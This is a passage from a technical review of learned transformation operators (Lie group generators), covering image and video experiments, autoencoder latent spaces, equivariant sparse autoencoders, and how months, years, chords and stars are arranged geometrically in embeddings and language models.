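The search adds very little error, so most of the error in the last column comes from small flaws in the learned generators. The error these flaws cause grows with the amount of change. Images produced by the learned rotation generator differed from the correct ones by up to 8% for turns of up to 20°, and one of the shears gave errors of up to 20%. When a pair of images combined all six changes, including shifts of 5.1 and 4.2 pixels, the estimates were only roughly right. Miao and Rao attribute this partly to changes that don't commute, since they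 applied the six one after another but their model uses a single exponential of a sum.

Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues tried much larger combinations of transformations on 1,000 patches of natural images, each 11 × 11 pixels. They shifted each patch by up to 5 pixels in both directions, rotated it by up to 180°, and stretched and skewed it by up to 50%, all at once. Their algorithm reproduced 85% of the transformed patches with a peak signal-to-noise ratio above 25 decibels, which means the typical error in a pixel was less than 5.6% of the full brightness range. Smoothing along the flow made the estimated amounts of each transformation considerably more accurate.

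In this experiment, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues supplied the six correct generators, and the algorithm only had to find the amount of each change. When they tested learning, each training set contained a single kind of change. The generators learned for shifts and rotations computed differences in brightness along the direction of motion, as the correct ones do. The experiments show that the algorithm can learn one generator at a time from large changes and can separate six large changes if it already has the generators. They don't show that it can learn six generators from large mixed changes.

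### Counting generators on a sphere

In those tests the experimenters knew how many generators to expect. For points on a sphere, Culpepper and Olshausen let the algorithm find the number, and three of its nine generators remained. Three is correct, even though the surface of a sphere has only two dimensions. With rotations about the x-axis and y-axis alone, a point on the equator can initially move only towards a pole, so it needs a rotation about the z-axis to move along the equator.

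Each of the two angles that specify a point typically changed by about 27° within a pair, so the paired points were not especially close together. The count is good evidence about the sphere because the dictionary was large enough to represent every possible 3 × 3 generator. The result also held when Culpepper and Olshausen made either penalty ten times larger or smaller. They had similar success with a torus, which they represented in four dimensions as a pair of circles.

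### Rotation with the depth missing

The problem is harder when the data omit one of the coordinates on which the generator acts. For example, a camera or an eye records where a point lies in the image but not how far away it is. In their 2023 study of moving dots, Connor and colleagues learned three-dimensional rotations from such two-dimensional views.

If K is the projection that drops the depth and x is a point's position in the last frame, its image n frames earlier is

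y = K exp(n(c₁Ψ₁ + … + c_MΨ_M))x

The unknowns are the coefficients and the depth of every point in the last frame. Two frames leave these quite ambiguous, because a small turn of a deep object can look like a large turn of a shallow one. A longer sequence reduces the ambiguity. If the object turns at a constant speed, the extra frames add no unknowns, because the motion across n frames has the same coefficients multiplied by n. In their main tests of depth inference, Connor and colleagues used 30 frames of 20 points on a rigid object that turned about 2° per frame.

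Learning started from three random generators. After about 200 steps the generators produced near-rotations, and they kept improving slowly over thousands more steps. By the end, the depths inferred with the learned generators were about as accurate as those inferred with the correct generators when noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 was added to the correct generators' entries.

The algorithm received as input which dot in one frame corresponded to which dot in the next, and it did badly when some dots moved independently of the object. Even so, the experiment suggests that a sequence of equal steps, such as activations for consecutive days, may contain enough information to infer a coordinate lost by projecting the activations onto too few dimensions.

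### Learning from film

When a film has simple camera motion, the transformation an algorithm should learn is approximately known in advance. Miao and Rao used 15 frames of a toy town, filmed from above by a camera that moved slowly to the right. From 10,000 pairs of patches, their algorithm learned a matrix similar to the generator of a horizontal shift in which content leaves the frame instead of wrapping around.

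Culpepper and Olshausen trained 16 generators on 11 × 11 pixel patches of film from a camera flying over a landscape. The generator with the largest norm was a shift in the main direction of motion. They then inferred the coefficients for each of 1,000 pairs of patches from a second film, and extended the same flow to predict later frames. Five frames ahead, the average signal-to-noise ratio was 7, compared with 5 when they replaced the exponential with the first-order formula and 1 when they assumed no change. If these figures are in decibels, as is usual, the errors contained 20%, 32% and 79% as much energy as the image.

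The exponential clearly extrapolates better than the first-order formula, as expected for any shift of several pixels. It is less clear how much the other 15 generators contribute, because Culpepper and Olshausen didn't compare the full dictionary with a model that can only shift. Camera motion was the main source of change in these films, so that simpler model might have done nearly as well.

In a separate experiment, they trained one generator on a natural image shifted by up to 3 pixels, and it reached a signal-to-noise ratio of 16. They warn that this generator would not shift random noise properly. Natural images contain little fine detail, so the training pairs hardly constrained how the generator shifts it. Miao and Rao avoided this problem by training on random images. The same fix isn't available for language models, because a generator fitted to their activations can learn only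 from the activations that text produces.

They also used the method to turn a blurred image into a sharper one, with 16 generators and patches of 8 × 8 pixels, and reached a signal-to-noise ratio of 9.6. Many sharp patches blur to the same blurred patch, so the coefficients have to supply the missing detail. The result shows that up to 16 numbers can describe the difference between the two versions of a patch, but not that a flow can predict the sharp version from the blurred one.

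### Fifteen free generators

Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues used film from a BBC wildlife series, which had a greater variety of motion. They started their largest model with 15 random generators and did not specify which transformations it should learn. After training, several generators shifted the whole patch. Others changed its brightness or contrast, or applied a mixture of these changes to part of it. The researchers could not interpret some of the generators.

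It is encouraging that the algorithm found shifts and changes in brightness and contrast, which people already recognise as simple. The uninterpretable generators could represent real but unfamiliar changes, mixtures that the penalty failed to separate, or whatever reduced the remaining error. There is no correct answer to compare them with, so the generators alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

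Their main quantitative result is a comparison with motion compensation, the method that video compression uses to avoid sending every frame in full. It divides a frame into blocks and describes each as a shifted copy of a block in the previous frame. Over 1,000 pairs of patches, accuracy was lowest with no transformation and rose steadily with whole-pixel shifts, then finer shifts, then models with additional learned generators.

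However, all of these models fit their coefficients to the frame they have to reproduce, so a model with more coefficients can match that frame more closely even if its generators are meaningless. The error counted only the central 81 pixels of each patch. To first order, 15 random generators offer 15 random directions in which to adjust those pixels. Without a penalty on the coefficients, they would remove 15/81 of the remaining squared error on average, or about 19%, an improvement of 0.9 decibels. The comparison doesn't include random generators, which would have been a useful baseline.

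Smoothing further complicates the comparison. A model with only shifts and smoothing substantially outperformed standard motion compensation with quarter-pixel shifts. Blurring a prediction usually lowers its squared error when the match is imperfect, so part of the improvement does not come from finding a better transformation. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues therefore suggest adding smoothing to ordinary motion compensation. They note that a compression scheme must also transmit the extra coefficients, and leave accounting for them to a separate paper.

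### Predicting a frame before it arrives

A fairer test uses only past frames, as Fiquet and Simoncelli (2023), in *A polar prediction model for learning to represent visual transformations*, did. Their model applies pairs of learned filters at every location in an image. Each pair gives a complex number z, with an amplitude and a phase. The model measures how far the phase advanced between the last two frames and assumes that it will advance by the same angle again:

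predicted z = z_t · (z_t z̄_{t−1}) / (|z_t||z_{t−1}|)

where z̄ is the complex conjugate. The fraction has length 1, so it rotates z_t without changing its amplitude. Training adjusts the filters to minimise the error in the next frame.

Fiquet and Simoncelli first tested the model on artificial data. When trained on shifted patches, it learned pairs of waves a quarter of a cycle apart, and when trained on rotated patches, it learned the equivalent waves around a circle. These pairs span the correct planes for their groups. When the data contained both shifts and rotations, the model could only learn a compromise set of filters, because shifts and rotations don't commute.

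On test clips from DAVIS, a collection of natural videos, the model reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 24.1 decibels. This was better than copying the last frame or using motion compensation based only on past frames. The model also beat two deep networks, even though one had about 30 times as many parameters as the model. Both networks had overfitted their training clips. Fiquet and Simoncelli remark that these networks could in principle have found a similar solution but apparently didn't.

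Predicting the next frame well is stronger evidence than a better reconstruction, because the model can't use its extra flexibility to fit the frame it is predicting. But the model gives each pair of filters its own angle at each location, whereas a one-parameter group would tie all the angles together in fixed ratios. The model's success therefore supports only the claim that local phases tend to keep turning at the same rate for one more frame, not that a few generators account for how the scene changes.

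A group acting on the image can't produce some of the changes seen on film. When a person walks past a wall, bricks appear that weren't visible before, so two identical frames can have different continuations depending on what was hidden. The same problem occurs at the edges of patches, where new content enters, so Culpepper and Olshausen in their shift experiment, and Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues on film, ignored errors near the border. A group also requires amounts to add, so the coefficients from the first frame to the second and from the second to the third should together account for the change from the first to the third. Culpepper and Olshausen's five-frame forecasts come closest to testing this, but they also depend on the camera's speed staying constant.

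### Do brains use such operators?

The evidence from neural recordings is only suggestive, because much of the case rests on resemblance. Fiquet and Simoncelli's filters respond to edges of particular orientations and sizes, like neurons in the visual area V1, and steps in their calculation resemble the responses of known types of V1 cell. But Olshausen and Field obtained V1-like filters in 1996 from a sparse code for still images, with no transformation in the model, so similar filters are weak evidence for operators.

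In *Primary visual cortex straightens natural video trajectories*, Hénaff, Bai and colleagues (2021) recorded populations of V1 neurons in anaesthetised macaques while showing them still frames from short video clips, then estimated how sharply the path of activity bends from frame to frame. They found that V1 makes the paths straighter, and therefore easier to extrapolate. Fiquet and Simoncelli's model offers one possible explanation, because steady motion gives a straight line when the coordinates are amplitude and phase, but many other codes could also straighten a path. Because the monkeys saw separate still frames, the experiment measured how V1 encodes each image and did not test whether the brain moves its activity from one point on the path to the next.

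Mental rotation seems a more promising place to look for an operator. Shepard and Metzler reported in 1971 that people take longer to compare two views of an object when the angle between the views is larger, which would make sense if they rotated a mental image through the angles in between. Iamshchinina, Kaiser and colleagues (2021), in *Perceived and mentally rotated contents are differentially represented in cortical depth*, found that V1 represents seen and mentally rotated content differently across its depth. This helps locate the rotated content but doesn't show how the brain produces it.

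*Dynamic context–based updating of object representations in the visual cortex* (2026) used brain scans to study how the brain represents objects that disappear from view while the surrounding scene rotates. When an object reappeared at an angle that fitted the rotation, activity in early visual cortex distinguished its shape better than when the angle didn't fit. The brain apparently uses the scene's rotation to anticipate the new view. But the analysis only distinguished wide from narrow outlines, so the brain's representation of the object could have rotated continuously or jumped straight to the expected view.

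Connor and colleagues compared their model of moving dots with human behaviour. Without depth information, a clockwise rotation looks the same as an anticlockwise one with near and far exchanged. Their model inferred a clockwise rotation 50.04% of the time, and in an earlier experiment people misjudged the direction 50.3% of the time. These figures agree because the display is ambiguous, and any unbiased method would choose each direction about half the time. Both the model and people judged the order of depths better after seeing more of the rotation, but more views would help almost any method. Connor and colleagues acknowledge that their optimisation procedure is not biologically plausible.

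Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed two more direct experiments. One would compare neural responses with the coefficients inferred from a film, and the other would use learned operators to make artificial films and measure how responses change with each coefficient. A still stricter test would apply Rao and Ruderman's procedure to neural activity by fitting a generator to the responses to small rotations and using it to predict the responses to large ones. None of the recordings described here provides such a test.

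## Operators in the latent spaces of trained networks

A generator for 28 × 28-pixel images has 784² = 614,656 entries, and learning it requires exponentiating it repeatedly. It can also describe only changes that are linear in the pixels, which excludes changes such as an object turning to show its far side. From 2019, researchers therefore applied generators to codes that a neural network computes from the image.

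The network is usually an autoencoder. Its encoder f compresses an image x into a short code z = f(x), and its decoder g rebuilds the image from the code. Researchers call the space of codes the latent space. A generator that acts there changes the image as follows:

x(t) = g(exp(tA) f(x))

The codes follow a linear flow, but the images need not, because f and g are non-linear.

An encoder can also learn to arrange the codes so that a linear generator fits them. Suppose a series of images follows a closed curve that never crosses itself, at an uneven speed. An encoder can send the image at time t to the point (cos t, sin t), where the generator J from the weekday example fits perfectly. This works for any shape of curve, and even for seven unrelated pictures in any order, because the encoder can place them at the seven weekday positions. If training rewards the encoder for producing codes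 that the operator fits, a good fit is weak evidence about how the data were arranged beforehand.

An encoder f that gives different images different codes preserves some properties of image transformations. A transformation h of the images becomes f ∘ h ∘ f⁻¹ on the codes. Two transformations that don't commute on the images therefore don't commute on the codes, and a transformation that returns each image to its start after twelve steps does the same for each code.

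### Closed paths in an autoencoder

Connor and Rozell (2019), in *Representing Closed Transformation Paths in Encoded Network Latent Space*, first trained their Manifold Autoencoder only to reconstruct its inputs. Then they froze it and learned generators from pairs of codes, using Culpepper and Olshausen's objective. Finally, they discarded the generators with small norms and trained the autoencoder and the remaining generators together, adding the operators' error to the reconstruction error. This last phase needs the reconstruction error because an encoder that gave every image the same code would make the identity a perfect operator.

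For their main experiment, they rotated handwritten digits from MNIST. Each training pair showed the same digit at two angles 6° apart. One of the ten generators ended up much larger than the rest, and they kept only that one. To test it, they inferred the coefficient between two codes 1° apart and extended the flow to a full turn. Before the final phase, the digit turned about 45° before it lost its shape. Afterwards, it turned through the full 360° with only small changes. One linear generator could not rotate a digit all the way round in the latent space that ordinary training had produced, so the encoder had to change.

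Recognition of digits rotated by large angles also worked well only after the final phase. Connor and Rozell stored the code of one upright example of each digit, then classified a rotated digit by how closely the operator could transform each stored code into the rotated digit's code.

Connor and Rozell trained an autoencoder with a five-dimensional latent space on motion-capture recordings of one person walking, then fitted ten generators to pairs of frames five apart. Three generators remained after training. Each produced a continuous walk, though the walks differed in speed, step length and posture. When Connor and Rozell extended the motion between two frames of a new recording, the operator's path followed the real one for several cycles, while extending a straight line in the latent space soon led to a meaningless pose that stopped changing. Most of the operator's error came from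 a slightly wrong walking speed.

They skipped the final phase here because the generators already worked, so an autoencoder trained only for reconstruction can produce codes that a linear generator fits. But a steady walk is already close to a loop in the recorded joint positions, and they also learned a walking operator directly from those recordings, so the encoder didn't need to change the shape of the data much.

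### Anchors in place of pairs

A variational autoencoder (VAE) turns each image into a small cloud of codes. Training also pulls these clouds towards a prior, a fixed distribution from which the decoder can generate new images. The usual prior is a Gaussian centred on the origin, which suits closed paths badly. If the days of the week lie on a circle of radius 1 around the origin, a standard two-dimensional Gaussian is 1.65 times as dense at the empty centre as at any of the days.

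Connor, Canal and Rozell (2020), in *Variational Autoencoder with Learned Latent Structure*, used operators to shape both the clouds and the prior. To draw a code for an image x, their model picks random coefficients, most of them near zero, and computes

z = exp(c₁Ψ₁ + … + c_MΨ_M) f(x) + noise

The cloud therefore stretches along the paths that the generators allow. The prior is the average of similar clouds around a set of example images, called anchor points. To work out how probable a code is under this prior, the model infers the coefficients that lead from each anchor point to that code.

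The model can train on single images because it pairs them with the anchors, so choosing anchors has the same effect as choosing pairs. The generators describe variation within a class if the anchors come from that class, and rotation if the anchors come from a single rotating digit. The encoder, decoder, anchors and generators all train together, so the encoder has even more opportunity to adapt to the operators.

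### Pairs without transformation labels

Most collections of photographs don't record what changed from one image to the next. In their 2021 work on digits, clothes and faces, Connor and colleagues paired each image with one of its five nearest neighbours in the final features of an existing network trained to recognise objects in photographs. For example, they paired a picture of one bald man with a picture of another, even though the pixels were quite different.

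They compared these pairs with nearest neighbours in the autoencoder's latent space. They judged stability by the real parts of the generators' eigenvalues, which are zero for a pure rotation. On MNIST, pairs from the recognition network gave smaller real parts for all but one of the 16 generators, and most of the resulting paths were nearly cyclic. Several generators learned from latent-space neighbours made codes diverge to infinity.

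The eigenvalues also help explain why sparse coefficients extrapolated better than dense ones in the same study, even though dense ones fitted the pairs more closely. After adjusting for the typical size of the coefficients, the median generator's largest real part was 0.031 with dense coefficients and 0.011 with sparse ones. If one unit is a typical move, 50 moves in the same direction would multiply the fastest-growing component by 4.7 in the dense model and by 1.7 in the sparse one.

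A stable operator can still change what a picture shows. One of the 40 operators learned from faces gives a woman a fringe in one direction and a higher forehead in the other, but both directions end at similar-looking men with fringes. Connor and colleagues regard this nearly closed path as an advantage because it keeps the codes in a familiar region. Real faces don't vary in a loop like this, but generators with nearly imaginary eigenvalues tend to produce such loops regardless of how the data vary.

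The same operator can also suit some images better than others. One that curves the bottom of a digit works on a 3, 5 or 6, but turns a 1 into something like an 8. Connor and colleagues therefore trained another network to set how far each operator may move each code, using a digit classifier to check that the label stayed the same. They tested the result by training a new classifier on ten examples of each digit, with altered copies generated as it trained:

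| How they altered the examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 81.5% |
| Elastic distortion | 80.4% |
| RandAugment, a standard mix of image alterations | 87.9% |
| Operators, with the same limits everywhere | 70.4% |
| Operators, with limits set by the network | 93.6% |

With the same limits everywhere, the operators made the classifier considerably worse. The limits that helped came from a classifier trained on the labelled MNIST data, so the 93.6% result depended on far more than ten labels per digit.

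### A network that infers the coefficients

*Manifold Contrastive Learning with Variational Lie Group Operators* (Fallah, Helbling and colleagues, 2023) drops the decoder and uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to two randomly altered copies of an image and different features to different images. The operators learn from each pair of altered copies, so they describe how the alterations change the features.

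Searching for the best coefficients at every step would take too long in a training run with hundreds of thousands of steps. Fallah and colleagues instead trained a network to estimate them from the features of both copies. The network outputs a distribution over the coefficients, from which they can draw several samples during training and keep the one that fits best. On points from a rolled-up sheet, this was about 16 times as fast as an exact search. When the network also set small coefficients to zero, two of the six generators remained, as with the exact search.

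A second network takes only one copy as input and outputs coefficients that should preserve what the image shows. The operators use these coefficients to create more altered copies directly in feature space. To save memory, Fallah and colleagues split the 512 features into blocks of 64 and gave each block its own small generators. This reduced a dictionary of 128 generators from 33.6 million entries to 4.2 million.

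They measured the quality of the features by training a linear classifier on them. Adding the operators raised accuracy from 89.0% to 90.0% on the CIFAR10 image collection and from 39.7% to 42.8% on the harder TinyImageNet. Without any labels, the second network also assigned different operators to different kinds of object, with one most likely for horses and deer and another for trucks, cars and aeroplanes.

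One of their control experiments shows that when a network adapts its features to the operators, the features can become easier to transport but less useful for recognising objects. Training normally holds the target fixed when comparing it with a transported feature, so the network can't improve the fit by moving the target. In a simplified version of the system, removing this restriction reduced accuracy on TinyImageNet from 38.7% to 32.0%, below the 36.3% that contrastive learning without any operators reached in the same setting.

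### One block for each transformation

*MANGO* (2024) takes the choice of pairs further by letting the researcher specify the transformations. The algorithm applies a chosen change, such as rotating or thickening a digit, by a known amount α between −1 and 1. It then encodes both versions and adjusts the generator A_m for that change to minimise

‖z₁ − exp(αA_m)z₀‖² + γ‖A_m‖²_F

MANGO is given the coefficients, so its autoencoder and generators can train together in a single phase. Training took 12 minutes, compared with 138 hours for the Manifold Autoencoder. Small generators take less compute to exponentiate, but the comparison also favours MANGO because the Manifold Autoencoder has to infer the coefficients.

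Each generator acts only on its own block of the code. *MANGO* (published in 2025) calls two operators disentangled if they are perpendicular when written as vectors. Miao and Rao's algorithm relied on the same property. Operators on separate blocks are always perpendicular, and they also always commute, which perpendicularity alone doesn't guarantee. For example, the generators of rotations about the x-axis and the y-axis are perpendicular, but those rotations don't commute.

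Separate blocks suit rotating and thickening, which give almost the same image in either order. On MNIST, the operators could combine the two changes:

| Change | Error with MANGO | Error with an ordinary autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.027 | 0.072 |
| Thickness | 0.022 | 0.093 |
| Both | 0.040 | 0.076 |

The researchers fitted linear transformations to the ordinary autoencoder's codes after training. MANGO's error was 47% to 76% lower than with this approach, though it was slightly worse at reconstructing untransformed images. The difference again shows how much easier the task is when the encoder can adapt. But the encoder couldn't represent both rotation and sideways shifts exactly in separate blocks, because the two don't commute on the images.

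### Learning the encoder and the group together

*Latent Space Symmetry Discovery* (Yang, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2023) introduces LaLiGAN, a method for finding operators that leave the overall distribution of codes unchanged. It needs neither pairs nor a list of transformations. LaLiGAN draws random coefficients, applies the resulting operator exp(w₁L₁ + … + w_KL_K) to the codes, and trains a discriminator to tell the transformed codes from the originals. It trains the generators L₁ to L_K and the encoder to fool the discriminator, while a reconstruction loss keeps the codes informative. For a system that changes over time, it applies the same operator to a state and its successor, so the discriminator can also detect whether the law of motion still holds.

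They prove that this design can approximate a wide range of non-linear transformations, provided that the group is compact, no transformation except the identity leaves any data point fixed, and every loop in the space of orbits can shrink to a point. The second condition alone excludes rotating a set of images that contains a plain ring, since the ring looks the same at every angle.

The discriminator can also accept a symmetry that does nothing. Suppose that all the codes fall on the line through (0, 0) and (1, 1). The generator

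L = [[2, −2], [−1, 1]]

sends every point on that line to zero, so exp(tL) leaves all the codes in place for every t. The discriminator can't tell the moved codes from the originals, although L describes no change in the data. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues force the encoder's last layer to use independent directions. They also subtract the average code from each batch, because a rotation about the origin would move a circle centred at (1, 1) and the discriminator would reject it.

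A discriminator that compares distributions could reject an operator that moves every count correctly. If small counts are more common than large ones, adding ten to every count changes the distribution.

### Fitting a matrix to a finished network

Erdogan and Lucic's equivariant SAEs are the closest link between this work and interpretability. They fit a matrix M, which predicts the effect of a quarter turn, to the activations of a trained network. M starts as the identity, which would be correct if the network ignored rotation. They considered learning symmetries in a further latent space, as LaLiGAN does, but decided against it because this would take the operator further from the activations they wanted to explain.

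The SAE and M are trained independently. Applying M to the SAE's reconstruction of the unrotated activation gives the rotated one. M also shows how rotation changes each dictionary element. If M leaves an element unchanged, that element represents something rotation doesn't affect, such as which shapes are present. An ordinary SAE may need a separate latent for each orientation of the same feature.

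They first tried the method on a toy model, in which they knew the correct features and each feature came in several transformed versions. The equivariant SAEs reconstructed the data less accurately than ordinary SAEs but recovered the features better, and they did so with far fewer parameters than ordinary SAEs that had extra latents for the transformed versions. The task became harder with more features. In a test with four versions of each, the single best latent detected a feature with an F1 score of 0.61 to 0.68 when there were eight features, but only 0.29 to 0.45 when there were 32. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.)

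They then trained classifiers on the SAEs' reconstructions of three image networks, using pictures with one simple shape in each quarter. The table gives average F1 scores when the classifiers could use 16 latents:

| Question about the picture | Ordinary SAE | Ordinary SAE with more latents | Best equivariant SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it contain this shape? | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| In this orientation? | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
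| In this position? | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| In this position and orientation? | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

Across different numbers of latents and different symmetries, the best equivariant SAE won 79 of 80 such comparisons. Part of its advantage on orientation and position may come from extra information. The latents are the same for every orientation, so the method has to be given the number of times to apply M, which indicates how far the picture has turned. This problem doesn't affect the first row or the tests on galaxies and blood cells, where the classifiers used only the latents and the equivariant SAEs also did best.

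The ordinary SAEs, however, reconstructed activations better for the large pretrained networks, though not for the two small autoencoders. In an earlier workshop version, *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), an ordinary SAE with a two-layer encoder caught up when 32 latents could be active at once. Some of the benefit may therefore come from using a few latents better, which matters less when many can be active.

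### How much a frozen network can show

The main objection to latent-space operators is that we can learn little about a network trained for another purpose from an encoder trained to make the operators fit. The rotating digits support this objection, since one operator could turn them all the way round only after the encoder had adapted. Erdogan and Lucic's result partly answers it, because the original networks were not trained to fit M. In the two small autoencoders, M still explained about 99% of the change in activations caused by a quarter turn.

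However, a quarter turn is an unusually easy test. It moves each pixel of a square image exactly onto another pixel, so it is a linear transformation P of the image. If the encoder and decoder were linear and reconstructed the images perfectly, M = fPg would give the correct activation every time. The small autoencoders have only one or two non-linear layers between the image and the activations that M acts on, so they may have preserved much of this linearity.

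The pictures are also simple. There are at most 112 patterns, counting every shape in every position and orientation, and a quarter turn only permutes them. A network with 256-dimensional activations could give each pattern its own direction, and an exact M would then exist. Its existence would reflect how the network represents the patterns, but would not require a smooth path from one orientation to the next.

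M explained about one to two thirds of the change in the larger networks. These are a harder test because other researchers had trained them to recognise everyday objects, galaxies or blood cells, without regard to whether a linear operator would fit. Orientation matters little for these tasks, and the activations barely change when the image turns. But a language model has to use the date to answer a question about dates, so it may represent a change of date more clearly, or less linearly.

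The experiment also doesn't show whether a network ever applies such a matrix itself. When Erdogan and Lucic rotate an image, the network recomputes its activations from the new pixels, and M only predicts the result. A transformer that works out which day comes three days after Monday has to get from Monday to Thursday without seeing new text. Testing whether it uses an operator to do this requires changing the activations while the model runs. Researchers have also tried this with maps fitted to language models.

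## The geometry of dates and counts in language models

In English text, "January" appears near "February" and "December" more often than near "August". A model that learns which words occur together therefore tends to give January a vector close to those of its neighbours in the calendar. Karkada and colleagues turned this observation into a theory that predicts the shape of the whole curve formed by the month vectors. When the theory's assumptions hold exactly, a single linear map takes each month's vector to the next month's.

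### From word counts to a circle

The theory starts with word embedding models such as word2vec, which give each word one fixed vector and learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. Let P_ij be the probability that words i and j appear together within a short window, and P_i the probability of word i. The excess over chance is

M_ij = (P_ij − P_iP_j) / (½(P_ij + P_iP_j))

Training such a model is roughly equivalent to choosing vectors whose inner products match M. With enough dimensions the Gram matrix of the embeddings equals M, if M has no negative eigenvalues. (The real M has many, and as a result the theory predicts the relative sizes of the components better than their absolute sizes.)

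Now number the months from 0 to 11 and suppose that M depends only on the interval between two months, so that M_mn = C(m − n), with intervals wrapping round the year. Take a wave whose entry for month n is cos(30°kn), where k is a whole number. Multiplying it by M gives, for month m,

Σ C(d) cos(30°k(m − d)) = cos(30°km) · Σ C(d) cos(30°kd)

where d runs over the twelve intervals. The sine terms for d and −d cancel because C is the same in both directions. The wave is therefore an eigenvector, with eigenvalue λ_k = Σ C(d) cos(30°kd), and the matching sine wave has the same eigenvalue. For each k from 1 to 5, the embedding of month m contains the pair

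√(λ_k/6) · (cos 30°km, sin 30°km)

The months therefore lie on up to five circles in separate planes, turning 30° a month in the first plane, 60° in the second, and so on. They also have a single coordinate, for k = 6, that alternates in sign from month to month.

Suppose M is 1 for a month with itself and halves with each month of separation. The first three eigenvalues are 1.98, 0.98 and 0.61, and the radii of the circles are in the ratio 1 to 0.70 to 0.55. The slowest circle is the largest, so a plot of the two leading principal components shows a ring. The second circle bends this ring into a saddle in three dimensions, which researchers compare to a Pringle crisp.

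Karkada and colleagues found the predicted geometry in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. When they treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word, the 365 dates also followed the predicted curves. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* repeats the test on the months of the year, using a smaller sample of Wikipedia. The interval alone explained 87% of the variation in M between months, and the embeddings turned by a median of 31° a month in the first plane and 66° in the second.

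### The circle without its own data

The circle doesn't depend on the months appearing near each other. Karkada and colleagues set every month-to-month entry of M to zero, as if months met only by chance, and trained embeddings with 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and their inner products came close to the deleted values. (They left "May" out of the plot because it is also a verb.)

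The missing information came from other words. "Ski" occurs more often with December than with August, and "beach" occurs more often with August, so the time of year affects a large part of M. In the model Karkada and colleagues use to explain the result, the seasonal eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words, while deleting the 144 entries for pairs of months makes a change of fixed size. Ten seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

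Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found a similar overlap in an autoencoder that compresses a list of the words in a passage. The months formed a circle, with "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they occur with, so the presence of "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". An operator that rotates the month circle would also rotate the seasonal part of these other words, so it couldn't edit the month alone.

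As Prieto and colleagues gave their autoencoder more dimensions, the circle faded and the months became perpendicular to each other. The network only had to reproduce a list of words, which is easiest when each word has its own direction. A word embedding model, by contrast, has to match M regardless of how many dimensions the model has. A circular pattern in the statistics therefore doesn't make every network learn a circle.

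### One step as an orthogonal map

Moving forward one month turns plane k by 30k°. This map is orthogonal, so it preserves lengths and angles, and it is the same for every month. Unless the alternating coordinate is present, the map has a generator that turns each plane k at a rate proportional to k. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* reports that this coordinate is usually negligible in natural data. The operator has to turn every plane that matters, because rotating January by 30° in the largest plane alone produces a vector that matches February in that plane and January everywhere else.

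The same is true of any transformation of the words that leaves M unchanged: an orthogonal matrix carries every embedding to its new position.

Years have a beginning and an end, which makes them harder. Karkada and colleagues model the excess co-occurrence of two years as exp(−|x − y|/σ), where x and y are their positions on a scale from −1 to 1. The embedding still consists of waves, but they no longer come in pairs of equal frequency. If the similarity falls slowly across the range, the two leading coordinates approach multiples of

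sin(πx/2) and cos(πx)

Plotted against each other, sin(πx/2) and cos(πx) trace an arch, part of a parabola, because cos(πx) = 1 − 2 sin²(πx/2). Higher frequencies add ripples in further dimensions. The theory matched the curves for the years 1700 to 2020 in both the Wikipedia embeddings and Gemma.

Both leading coordinates slow to a halt at the ends of the range, so the first few years are bunched together, as are the last few. No linear flow on these two coordinates can reproduce this. The least-squares fit still moves the second coordinate at 85% of its top speed when it reaches the last year, and continues past the end of the arch.

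The years bunch together because the plot discards the other coordinates. In the full embedding, the inner product of two years depends only on the difference between them, so each year is the same distance from the next, and a single orthogonal map takes every year except the last to its successor. Karkada and colleagues also found that the curve looks much the same whichever start and end years they choose, so the bunching shifts when those years change. A researcher fitting an operator to years should therefore keep more components than a plot needs, although the higher components are smaller and more easily lost in noise.

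### Chords and stars

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* generalises the argument to any finite or compact group. Choose a starting word, and suppose that exactly one member of the group carries it to each other word. Every word then has a group member g as its label. If the group leaves M unchanged, the coordinates of word g are scaled entries of matrices ρ(g), where each ρ is one of the group's irreducible representations. These matrices multiply in the same way as the group members do, so

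ρ(hg) = ρ(h)ρ(g)

and multiplying by ρ(h) applies the transformation h to every word at once. For the months, the matrices are the rotations by 30k°.

| Items | Transformations | Variation explained by the symmetry | Cosine between predicted and actual vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months in Wikipedia | Shifts round the year | 87% | 0.96 |
| 24 chords in Bach chorales | Transposition and inversion | 82% | 0.98 |
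| 188 stars and constellations in Mistral Large 2 | Rotations of the sky | 49% | 0.92 |

The chords are the major and minor triads in 371 chorales. In the leading plane, raising a chord by a semitone turns it by 150°. Raising it by a fifth, which is seven semitones, turns it by 1,050°, or 30° short of three full turns. Chords a fifth apart are therefore neighbours, as in the "circle of fifths" that musicians use to relate keys. Transposition could have a generator because it rotates this plane, but inversion reflects the plane, which no continuous flow within it can do.

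In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) asked language models of around 100 billion parameters about objects that are close together in the night sky, and were able to decode a map of the sky from most of the models. For objects left out of the fit, the decoded positions explained up to 65–85% of the variance, and the median error was as low as 12° to 21°.

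Rotating the sky about the axis through a star leaves that star in place, so many rotations carry one star to another and the labels above don't work. A related theorem covers this case and predicts that the coordinates are spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sines and cosines on a sphere. The three of degree one are the ordinary coordinates of a point on the sphere, and there are five of degree two. The degree-two pattern also appeared in Mistral Large 2 (123 billion parameters), with a cosine of 0.73 compared with 0.17 for shuffled objects. An operator that rotated only the three degree-one coordinates would not rotate these five.

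The link from the stars to text is weaker. Embeddings from four old stargazing guides had a cosine of 0.55 to the true sphere, compared with 0.22 when shuffled. But the researchers chose these four from 24 astronomy books because their word counts already correlated with positions in the sky. A Wikipedia sample 130 times as large showed no such correlation. So some text does carry the pattern, and a large model has probably read much more such text. The theorems also concern trained word embeddings, so their success with a transformer's activations is an empirical finding.

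### Distance along the curve

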